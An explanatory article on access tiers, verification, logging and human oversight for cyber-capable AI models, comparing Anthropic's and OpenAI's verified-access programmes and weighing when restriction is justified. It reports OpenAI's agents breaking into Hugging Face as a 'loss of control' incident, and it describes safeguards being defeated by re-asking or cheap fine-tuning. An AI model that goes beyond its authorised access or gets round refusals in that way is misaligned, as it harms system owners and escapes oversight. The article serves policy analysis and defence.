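# Responsible-use frameworks for powerful AI: access tiers, logging, auditing and human intervention

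## What a responsible-use framework has to settle

A responsible-use framework is a set of rules on who may use an AI system, for what, with which data and under what supervision, and the means of checking and enforcing them. It involves at least a provider, which develops or supplies the system, and a deployer, which puts it to use. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers, of ChatGPT and Claude respectively, and a bank whose programmers work with Claude is a deployer. Governments are also a party, and in 2026 the United States government intervened rather abruptly.

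Responsible-use frameworks need rules on use because engineers can't remove the harmful uses of many AI capabilities and keep the useful ones. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software. A company's security staff look for a flaw to fix it and an attacker looks for the same flaw to exploit it, but until one of them acts on the result, their work may be identical, down to the words they type. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds that AI is dual-use in another sense, because people can modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. Rules on use therefore do little if users can obtain and modify the system.

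The usual first line of defence is a safeguard classifier, an automated filter that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classes as forbidden. In its developer guide *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI says it may also reroute suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, and that legitimate security work may trigger this by mistake. Better classifiers will make fewer such mistakes, but the text of a request usually can't establish whether the person asking owns the server involved, since an attacker can claim ownership too. A responsible-use framework has to settle who verifies ownership by other means, and how.

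Rules are harder to set for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or even days. What an agent can do depends on its tools as well as its training. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, separates a system's absolute capabilities, everything it could do given any tools, from its contextual capabilities, what it can do right now with the tools and connections it has. A model that is able to browse the web can't do so without an internet connection. The paper also counts capabilities that a system could gain through its own actions. For example, a model that fails at adding six-digit numbers can still get the sum if it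 can browse to an online calculator. Permission to use a model in a chat window therefore doesn't settle whether the same model may run with a terminal and the company's passwords. The rules have to define an authorised scope, the systems, data and actions that a user or an agent has permission to touch, and somebody has to revisit that scope whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### Where the idea comes from

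Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, described an approach he called structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy. Users reach the model over the internet, and the developer sets conditions, watches for violations and withdraws access when necessary. AI researchers at the time mostly argued about whether to release a model's code and weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output). Shevlane thought this question was too narrow because a model is a tool as well as information, and a developer can share the tool while keeping the information.

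He argues against merely withholding information on the grounds that know-how is dual-use, so no amount of disclosure lets users achieve only good ends. Users learn either too little to work with the technology at all or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either couldn't run the chatbot or found substitute code online and had full use of it.

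Shevlane also distinguishes controls built into the software from procedural ones. To keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet applicants and reject those who want the model for diagnosis. Vetting is attractive because it leaves the capability intact for everyone else, and most of the discussion of access tiers below builds on it.

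Controls of this sort are older than AI. Shevlane notes that laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen the orders, since a customer could use the product for research or for a weapon. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed the governance of hazardous fields, including biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that limits on internal access and use were one of the recurring themes. Statistical offices have long controlled confidential records in a similar way. They give accredited researchers access for approved projects in a controlled setting, and staff check the results before releasing them. These cases differ from AI in one important way. A licensing office can examine each proposed use of a toxin or data set because the number of uses is limited, but a general-purpose model has more uses than any office could list,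 most of them harmless.

### Users, purposes, data, supervision, breach

A framework has to settle five questions. The one about users requires defining a user, which may be a person, an organisation, a job role or an agent acting for any of these. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for vetted security professionals, approval of one account doesn't extend to the same company's other accounts. Consultancies are a harder case because the vetted firm's staff probe other companies' systems. Anthropic requires a separate approval for work on behalf of customers.

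OpenAI's early rules for its GPT-3 models, as Shevlane describes them, sorted purposes into three groups. Extracting keywords from a passage counted as generally safe, spam was forbidden, and OpenAI judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. The case-by-case group creates the most work because someone has to review each application, relying largely on the applicant's own account of the intended use.

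A framework has to settle what data users may put into the system or let an agent open, such as patient files or source code, and what the provider keeps afterwards. A provider that deletes everything immediately has no records to search for signs of misuse, but a deployer with confidential files would often prefer immediate deletion. Anthropic makes retention a condition of its cyber programme, though an organisation that already holds an exemption for certain models may do internal work without it.

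Supervision includes any means of noticing misuse or error and acting on it, such as automated monitoring, logs, and approval gates where the system waits for a person's decision. A provider can't do all of this from a distance. Anthropic therefore asks companies with internal "red teams", staff who attack the company's own systems to test them, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems authorises each test in advance. Anthropic relies on the company's confirmation that this supervision takes place.

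A framework also has to settle what happens when someone breaks its rules, because without consequences the rules are only advice. A provider's main sanction is to narrow or withdraw access, and it is in regular use. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only a subset of its bans. The count doesn't measure how many offenders escaped a ban or came back under another name. Providers can face consequences too. California has sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

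### Safety frameworks, acceptable-use policies and release decisions

People in the industry often use "framework" to mean a developer's safety framework, which ties levels of capability to precautions. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company responded, according to Fortune (2026), with precautions that included automated monitoring and "trusted access for advanced capabilities". Trusted access is a rule about users, so in this case the safety framework created the need for a responsible-use framework but did not supply its contents. Toh and Jain (2026) argue more generally, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, that developers' safety frameworks and the regulations built on computing thresholds set out what a developer must do as capability rises but specify little about who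 downstream may have the capability. This seems fair as a description of those documents, though detailed conditions for users do exist elsewhere, for example in the terms of a particular access programme at Anthropic.

An acceptable-use policy lists purposes that are forbidden to all users. Anthropic's applies in full even to verified members of its cyber programme, who are still barred from extortion and election interference. A provider must also decide who may do the dangerous things that the policy doesn't forbid, and who checks.

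A release decision is a developer's choice of whether to offer a model and in what form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. A developer needs rules for customers only once it offers them a model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone may download. A model's place on this gradient determines how much of a framework the provider can enforce. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the provider can't monitor that copy, update its safeguards or revoke access to it. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

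TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises the December 2026 policy of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer committed to open weights. The policy provides for separate assessments of downloadable models and of the service on DeepSeek's own website. DeepSeek must also test any model it may release for download without the hosted service's safeguards, because users could run it that way. A deployer that runs a downloaded model in-house can still impose rules on its own staff, but the provider's rules apply, at best, as licence terms.

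### Provider, deployer and state

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company asks Claude to write working attack code against the software that controls the company's own grid. Anthropic, as provider, counts power grid tests among the riskiest work in its cyber programme and permits them only for specially approved organisations. The electricity company, as deployer, must show that it is authorised to test such systems, and then decides which employees, up to a maximum of 25, receive permission. The state also has a say, because Anthropic reviews every application for this level of access with the US government.

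Anthropic, the company and officials can each stop the engineer by refusing, and each has information that the others lack. Anthropic has the text of the request and the application file. The company knows whether the engineer belongs to the testing team and whether anyone scheduled a test for tonight. Officials may know of a threat to the grid that neither Anthropic nor the company has heard of. If the engineer aimed the code at a supplier's system instead of the company's own, the request might be worded exactly the same. Quite possibly only the company could notice the change, and it would have to check.

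Provider, deployer and state are roles, and one organisation can hold more than one. A developer whose staff use an unreleased model is its own deployer. For that case, Stix and colleagues recommend an internal policy on who may use the model and under what conditions, with access levels based on need and possibly on security clearance. Public bodies can also be deployers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes NATO and the EU's cyber agency ENISA as users of OpenAI's models.

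The state's role is the least settled. Shevlane imagined it setting general rules, as governments do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. In June 2026 the US government acted more directly. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI was limiting a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Earlier that month Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected, "No law. No process. No oversight." Unnamed sources in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), said that by July the administration was choosing which companies got the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approves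 releases. The measures in these reports address who may use a model, but hardly any of the other questions a framework has to settle.

These questions became pressing in 2026 because the large providers stopped giving everyone the same safeguards. OpenAI began its trusted-access pilot in February, then added further tiers in April and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with additional training for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. By November a limited group of verified customers had GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, the company claims that the model helped to create working attack code for 948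 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A false identity, which gained a user little when everyone had the same safeguards, may now get them a model that writes attack code on request, so a provider that checks its users badly weakens the safeguards on the model itself.

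## Access tiers: how users are verified and what each tier unlocks

An access tier is a level of permission that assigns particular models, capabilities and safeguards to a class of verified users. A subscription that sells more messages for more money isn't an access tier, because the provider learns little about the buyer beyond the fact that they paid. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security professionals, by contrast, neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees access. Verification alone doesn't create an access tier if verified customers all get the same model and filters as everyone else.

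What a verified user can do with OpenAI's Daybreak also depends on her workspace, the model and whether she has switched Daybreak on. Suppose a security engineer has permission for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, and asks the model GPT-6 Astra to help confirm a suspected flaw. If her employer holds only Blue, Astra keeps its standard safeguards. If OpenAI has also approved the employer's workspace for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, and she has switched Daybreak on, her Blue permission gets her "reduced refusals", meaning that the model turns down fewer security requests.

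### From application to withdrawal

An organisation applies through someone authorised to act for it. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, and only from an owner or admin of the account that will use the access. At OpenAI, any employee can start an application, but an admin has to submit it. The applicant describes the team's work and how it plans to use the model, so the provider can compare later use with the stated purpose.

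The provider then checks identity. An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie to tie the document to the person holding it. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI checks companies through Persona, an identity-verification firm, which emails the company's contact for a "Know Your Business" check, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. This is the corporate version of the identity check a bank runs before opening an account. Passing such a check is good evidence that the person or company exists, but it doesn't establish that they know how to test software or that they mean well.

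Anthropic asks for more from organisations that want its Red Team Access tier, which permits simulated attacks. A security testing firm must show one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of the incident-response association FIRST, or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme, for example with a current audit certificate, and the team's competence.

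Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This seems right, since anyone can write their own LinkedIn profile, but an impostor would have to deceive an accreditation body as well as Anthropic. Anthropic can still refuse applicants with good credentials. The reasons it listed in October 2026 include some that have little to do with competence, such as the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a government compels access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

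Approved accounts are worth stealing, so individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must register at least one physical FIDO2 security key, a small device that they plug in or tap when signing in. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the genuine website, so an attacker who lures the owner to a fake login page gets nothing to reuse. OpenAI doesn't accept a software passkey as a substitute. It also switches off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in. OpenAI says individual Blue users must meet these requirements even if they work in a company's shared workspace, though companies that apply as organisations follow separate rules.

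A program usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string that works like a password, and anyone who copies the key can use the model without logging in. Anthropic requires even members of its lowest tier, Defense Access, to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use fixed keys at all. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements in software, and a workspace stays inactive until its API key settings comply. It asks the organisation to attest that it carries out background checks, which is a much weaker assurance.

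On most of Anthropic's products, approval takes effect only after an admin assigns the access to a particular workspace or staff role. At OpenAI, the owner of the customer's API organisation enables Daybreak for a named project, and keys from other projects won't work. Neither company lets customers attach the access to the default workspace or project, probably because ordinary staff and customer traffic tend to end up there.

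Renewal is the least developed step. Anthropic states no expiry date for approvals, though it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Providers recheck existing members when the rules or the models change. OpenAI gave its individual users until 1 October 2026 to obtain a hardware key or lose access, and Anthropic reassessed its members when it introduced new models in October. But because providers set the timing of these checks, a testing firm that changes hands and loses its certified staff could keep its access until someone tells the provider or the new owners misuse it.

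### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's present tiers began with access for selected partners. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release generally, to large firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such models generally.

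Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its less specialised Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. It also tried offering the capability inside a product, and by August customers could use the successor model through Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On 6 October the company merged Glasswing and the verification programme, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported.

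Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high severity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the partners' figures come from 33 survey reports, that organisations sorted their findings in different ways, and that fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, and it may well be right. The count is good evidence that vetted organisations used their access, but weaker evidence that their systems are now safer, because a flaw leaves a system open until it is patched.

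All three tiers of the merged programme include the same models, currently Claude Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards let through.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported security flaws are real. It is the only tier open to individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. It has no default limit on the number of users per organisation.

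Red Team Access also allows up to 75 people per organisation to carry out authorised attacks on systems and develop attack code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* lists deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems among the actions the safeguards still block.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for teams that test systems such as flight software and interbank transfers. Anthropic expects applicants, even those that operate a power grid, to set out the activities they can't carry out under Red Team Access. Members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic admitted under an earlier procedure before the present tiers existed, moved into this tier without fresh approval for the models they already used.

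Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting, and one that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

Every admin of the organisation counts towards its limit of 75 or 25 users. If a company exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A company may add only people from the team it named in its application. Anthropic's Team plan, for smaller customers, can hold only Defense Access. On that plan, the access applies to every user automatically, and the admin can't restrict it to security staff.

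The separate approval for client work covers one service or product at a time. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the vetted firm's own staff operate the model and review what the client receives. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write prompts, because it has vetted the firm but not the firm's customers.

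Verification in this programme also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards for biological research apply in every tier, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access who asks about a dangerous virus faces the same restrictions as any other customer. This is sensible, because penetration-testing certificates are not evidence of competence in a laboratory. A comparable tier for the life sciences would need different evidence, perhaps an institution's biosafety approvals, and reviewers able to judge it.

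### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is the current name of OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, on the grounds that risk depends on the user as well as the model. The company wanted to rely on objective criteria, mainly identity checks, and to automate them over time. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of another specialised model. OpenAI introduced the current two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

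The Blue tier is for defensive work and is open to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. The Red tier is for authorised attacks and research into new flaws. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI notes that a few individuals may have it as an exception. A company with Blue needs separate approval for Red.

Blue unlocks very little on OpenAI's newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 models it does so only inside an organisation that also holds Red, and on the 6.2 models it has no effect for anyone. A freelance researcher with a hardware key and a verified passport therefore gets the same safeguards on the latest models as someone who has shown no identification. OpenAI may intend to extend Blue later, as it has partly done for Astra.

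Red reduces refusals on the general models and gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security work. Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests to it only from approved network addresses. Companies must also enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. This routes every login through the company's own identity system, so when an employee leaves, the company can close one account and cut off the rest.

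Reduced refusals are off by default at several levels. After OpenAI approves a company, an admin enables Daybreak for chosen staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user who signs in through ChatGPT must then turn on a switch before making a request. A program that uses the API specifies the tier in each request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a request without a specified tier gets standard safeguards, whereas earlier models used the highest tier available to the account. These defaults mainly prevent accidents, such as a routine coding task running with offensive capabilities nobody asked for. They would do little to stop someone who had taken over an account, because that person could turn on the switch too.

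OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak access, pass other people's requests through it, or build it into products for customers. Like Anthropic's limits on client work, these rules are meant to keep unverified people from gaining access through a verified firm. As an exception, selected partners (Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks) may use the models in security products and client work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. What these partners' clients can do with the models therefore depends largely on how carefully each partner controls what they can ask.

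The table compares the two programmes as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue, with occasional exceptions for Red |
| Effect of a higher tier | Fewer blocks on the same models | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models |
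| Identity check | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Identity check for individuals; Know Your Business check for organisations |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in and short-lived keys; higher tiers add controlled devices, network limits and background checks | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
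| Who may use it | Unlimited by default in Defense, 75 people in Red Team, 25 in Specialized | Users and projects within the organisation's approval |
| Activation | Admin assigns a workspace or role; automatic on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Admin enables a role or project; on newer models the user or program also selects Daybreak |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Forbidden outside a partner programme |

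### What the tiers change in tests

Anthropic tested its tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each safeguard setting tested, for 50 trials per setting. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded, Help Net Security reports. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat reports a 67.6% success rate for the model without safeguards.

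In these results, the biggest step in what the tiers unlock is from Defense to Red Team. The Red Team figure of 68% is practically the same as the 67.6% without safeguards. No safeguard intervened in the 16 Red Team failures, so they probably reflect the limits of the model. (67.6% of 50 trials is not a whole number, so the figure without safeguards must come from a different number of attempts or from an average of scores.) With only ten distinct challenges, a gap of several percentage points would mean little.

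The benchmark can't distinguish Red Team from Specialized Access. ETV Bharat treats the result without safeguards as the Specialized result, but Help Net Security describes that tier as having the fewest blocks, so it may still have some. Red Team users still face blocks on things like ransomware and physical harm, but none of the trials triggered them. A test of the difference between the tiers would need challenges that trigger those blocks.

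The Defense result counts completed operations, so it could understate the help that an attacker with Defense Access would get. A trial that the safeguards blocked "at some point" may have made substantial progress first, and the attacker would keep whatever the model had produced by then. The test also doesn't measure how often the safeguards stop legitimate defensive work. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked on work their tier allows.

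OpenAI has published a similar comparison of how many sensitive requests its models completed, such as requests for ways around a login or ways to gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports these figures and explains why Blue made so little difference. A request can fail because a separate filter stops it or because the model's training leads it to decline. Blue removed filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't change its training, which apparently accounted for nearly all the refusals on these requests.

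At Anthropic, the same Opus 5.5 went from no successes to 34 when only the safeguard settings changed. The companies used different tasks and measures, so the 95% and 68% figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest two ways to build a tier. A provider can put adjustable filters around one capable model, or train a separate model that refuses fewer requests and restrict who may use it. With adjustable filters, a mistake in the settings could expose the capability to the model's everyday users. A separate model is easier to withhold entirely, but the provider has to train it and replace it as the general models improve. OpenAI, for example, will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027 and has told customers to move to a newer model.

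None of these trials involved an applicant or a customer, so they don't show whether outsiders get in or whether verified users behave well. To measure how often outsiders get in, a provider could hire testers to apply with false papers and count how many it approved, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. To judge how well verified users behave, it would have to compare misuse among verified and unverified users, allowing for the greater damage verified users can do per request.

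### How verification can fail

Anthropic's study of 832 bans doesn't show how members of its Cyber Verification Program behave. The study covers bans through March 2026, and Anthropic still described the program as upcoming on 7 April, so none of the accounts could have been verified when they were banned.

An outsider might gain access by applying under a false identity. Requirements are stricter at higher tiers. Red Team Access requires an accreditation or a year-old business with certified testers, which probably works quite well against casual attempts. Defense Access requires much less, mainly an identity check, a description of the work and a promise about account security. Anthropic's two-day decision target also leaves little time for investigation. The company's safeguard settings partly compensate for these weaknesses, since Defense Access unlocked only four of the 50 benchmark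 operations.

An attacker may find it easier to take over a verified account than to get verified. Hardware keys, weekly API key changes and lists of approved network addresses each protect against a different part of this danger. A hardware key protects the login, but not an API key that a programmer has pasted into a shared file. Replacing API keys every week limits how long a stolen one works, though a week is a long time when a model can carry out an operation by itself. An address list helps more because a stolen key won't work from an outside network, but it doesn't stop someone already inside the company's network.

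Sharing access is harder to prevent because the verified user cooperates. A provider can cap the number of accounts and forbid resale, and Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. But two colleagues who share one login may look like one heavy user. Tying a login to a physical device makes sharing less convenient, at least for people in different places.

Another gap is that verifying a company doesn't establish that its employees are who they claim to be. In 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to obtain remote jobs at US technology firms under false pretences, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The case didn't involve a breach of any access tier, but if such a firm had a Team plan with Defense Access, the impostor would receive that access automatically, like every other user on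 the plan. Anthropic doesn't require background checks for Defense Access. It does for Red Team Access, but the employer carries them out, and the employers in the 2025 case had hired the operatives.

Tiers also govern only customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own, and no check on applicants would have stopped them. Alex Goller of Illumio, which sells network segmentation tools, told Infosecurity Magazine that model guardrails were never the main means of control. In his view, organisations need to see what an agent is doing and use their own infrastructure to limit what it can reach. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point holds for verified customers too, because approval from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't keep an agent inside the systems that its user has permission to test.

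Finally, verification can fail by keeping legitimate users out. Goller also said that Hugging Face's own responders were unable to use frontier models while they dealt with the attack. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes this gap, but it does so only for organisations that apply in time. If Anthropic's review met its target, a company that first applied on the day of a break-in would still have standard safeguards for up to two days of the emergency. Its admin might then still have to assign the access to the right people.

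## When restricting access is justified, and who should decide

Every access tier shuts out some people who would have used the model well, as Hugging Face's responders found in July, so whoever sets the tier needs a good argument for it. The argument has four premises:

1. The capability adds materially to a person's power to do harm.
2. Would-be misusers can't get its equal elsewhere.
3. Verification separates legitimate users from misusers well enough.
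4. The harm prevented exceeds the loss to the legitimate users shut out.

The argument fails if any of the four premises is false. For example, if misusers can download an equally good model, even perfect verification will not keep the capability from them. Somebody also has to check the premises for each model and recheck them over time, because a capability that only one company offers in April may be free to download by December.

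### Added power to do harm

A capability adds materially to someone's power to do harm if it lets them do damage they couldn't do before, or couldn't do as cheaply. The baseline should be what the same person could do with a search engine, existing hacking tools and older models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures part of this with simulated company networks that a model has to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

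These networks have no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, and some security experts told Axios that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. Both are fair objections, but they apply mostly to skilled attackers, who could have found a good flaw anyway. Unskilled attackers gain more from a model that can plan and carry out the steps, and even skilled attackers gain speed. The premise is strongest for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in which AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. It is much weaker for a model that only explains known attacks a little better than its predecessor.

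### Equal models elsewhere

Misusers who are denied access to closed models can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It took two leading open-weight models, found closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months.

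AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. The models' safeguards hardly mattered, as V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but AISI got past this by asking again.

The estimate doesn't show how long open-weight developers will take to match Mythos Preview, and AISI warns against using it that way. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This doesn't contradict a lag of 4 to 7 months, because Mythos Preview was then only about three months old. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*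 adds that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attack code without objecting.

Restricting access to a closed model therefore probably gives defenders months of extra time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software on 1 April, and an open-weight model able to find the same flaw appears on 1 September. If the vendor ships a fix in May and the hospital installs it in June, the flaw is fixed before attackers who need such a model can get one. If the hospital doesn't update its software until December, it is exposed from September, and the restriction has only delayed the danger. Most of Anthropic's Glasswing partners didn't disclose how many flaws they had patched, so outsiders can't tell how well they used the time.

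The lag also limits how long a restriction can be justified. If the lag is five months and a developer restricts its model for a year, the restriction shuts out legitimate users for the last seven months while misusers have an open-weight equivalent. That equivalent may well be cheaper too. AISI estimates that the $85 attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, and on short tasks that both models solved reliably, V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. However, open-weight developers may train their models on the answers of closed models. If so, a restriction would leave them fewer answers to train on and might lengthen the lag.

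Equally capable models can also come from rival companies. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, relaying an Ars Technica report on AISI's tests, concludes that capabilities comparable to Mythos Preview's may already be emerging across the top models. This undercuts any claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but it matters less for the argument than an equally capable open-weight model would, because an attacker gains nothing by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI if OpenAI's model refuses the same requests.

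### Telling legitimate users from misusers

No verification is perfect, so the premise must be that it works "well enough", which depends on how much harm one misuser can do. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants are misusers, and the provider's checks reject 90% of the misusers and 10% of everyone else. The provider then admits 8,955 legitimate users and five misusers, a ratio of 1,791 to one. Admitting this group does more good than harm only if the average misuser does less than 1,791 times as much harm as the average legitimate user does good. Without checks the ratio would be 199 to one, so the checks let the provider tolerate nine times as much harm per misuser.

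A ratio of 1,791 to one is less reassuring than it sounds, because one attacker with a good model can hit thousands of victims. The calculation also assumes that misusers apply in the same way as everyone else, but a capable criminal group would put real effort into its application. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the rate at which its checks admit misusers, so the premise rests mainly on plausibility. The premise is more plausible at the higher tiers, which require more than proof of identity.

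Access checks burden honest people, but they can also delay serious attackers, even those who eventually get in. Only a remarkably capable attacker would pass every time, and those who fail have to steal an account or wait for an equally capable open-weight model, either of which takes time.

### What legitimate users lose

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI weighed the loss to legitimate users differently. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, by Axios' count, while OpenAI planned to verify thousands of users. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

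The contrast was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also initially limited its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The two companies were also restricting different models, so both could have been right if Mythos Preview was much more dangerous.

The number of organisations excluded overstates the loss, because many of them use software that organisations with access can fix. When Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, every iPhone owner benefits, including those without access to Mythos. Forty well-chosen organisations can therefore protect much of the world, but not software that only its owner would test, such as a regional hospital's booking system or a water company's control scripts. The owners of such software bear most of the loss from a narrow release, and they often have the weakest defences.

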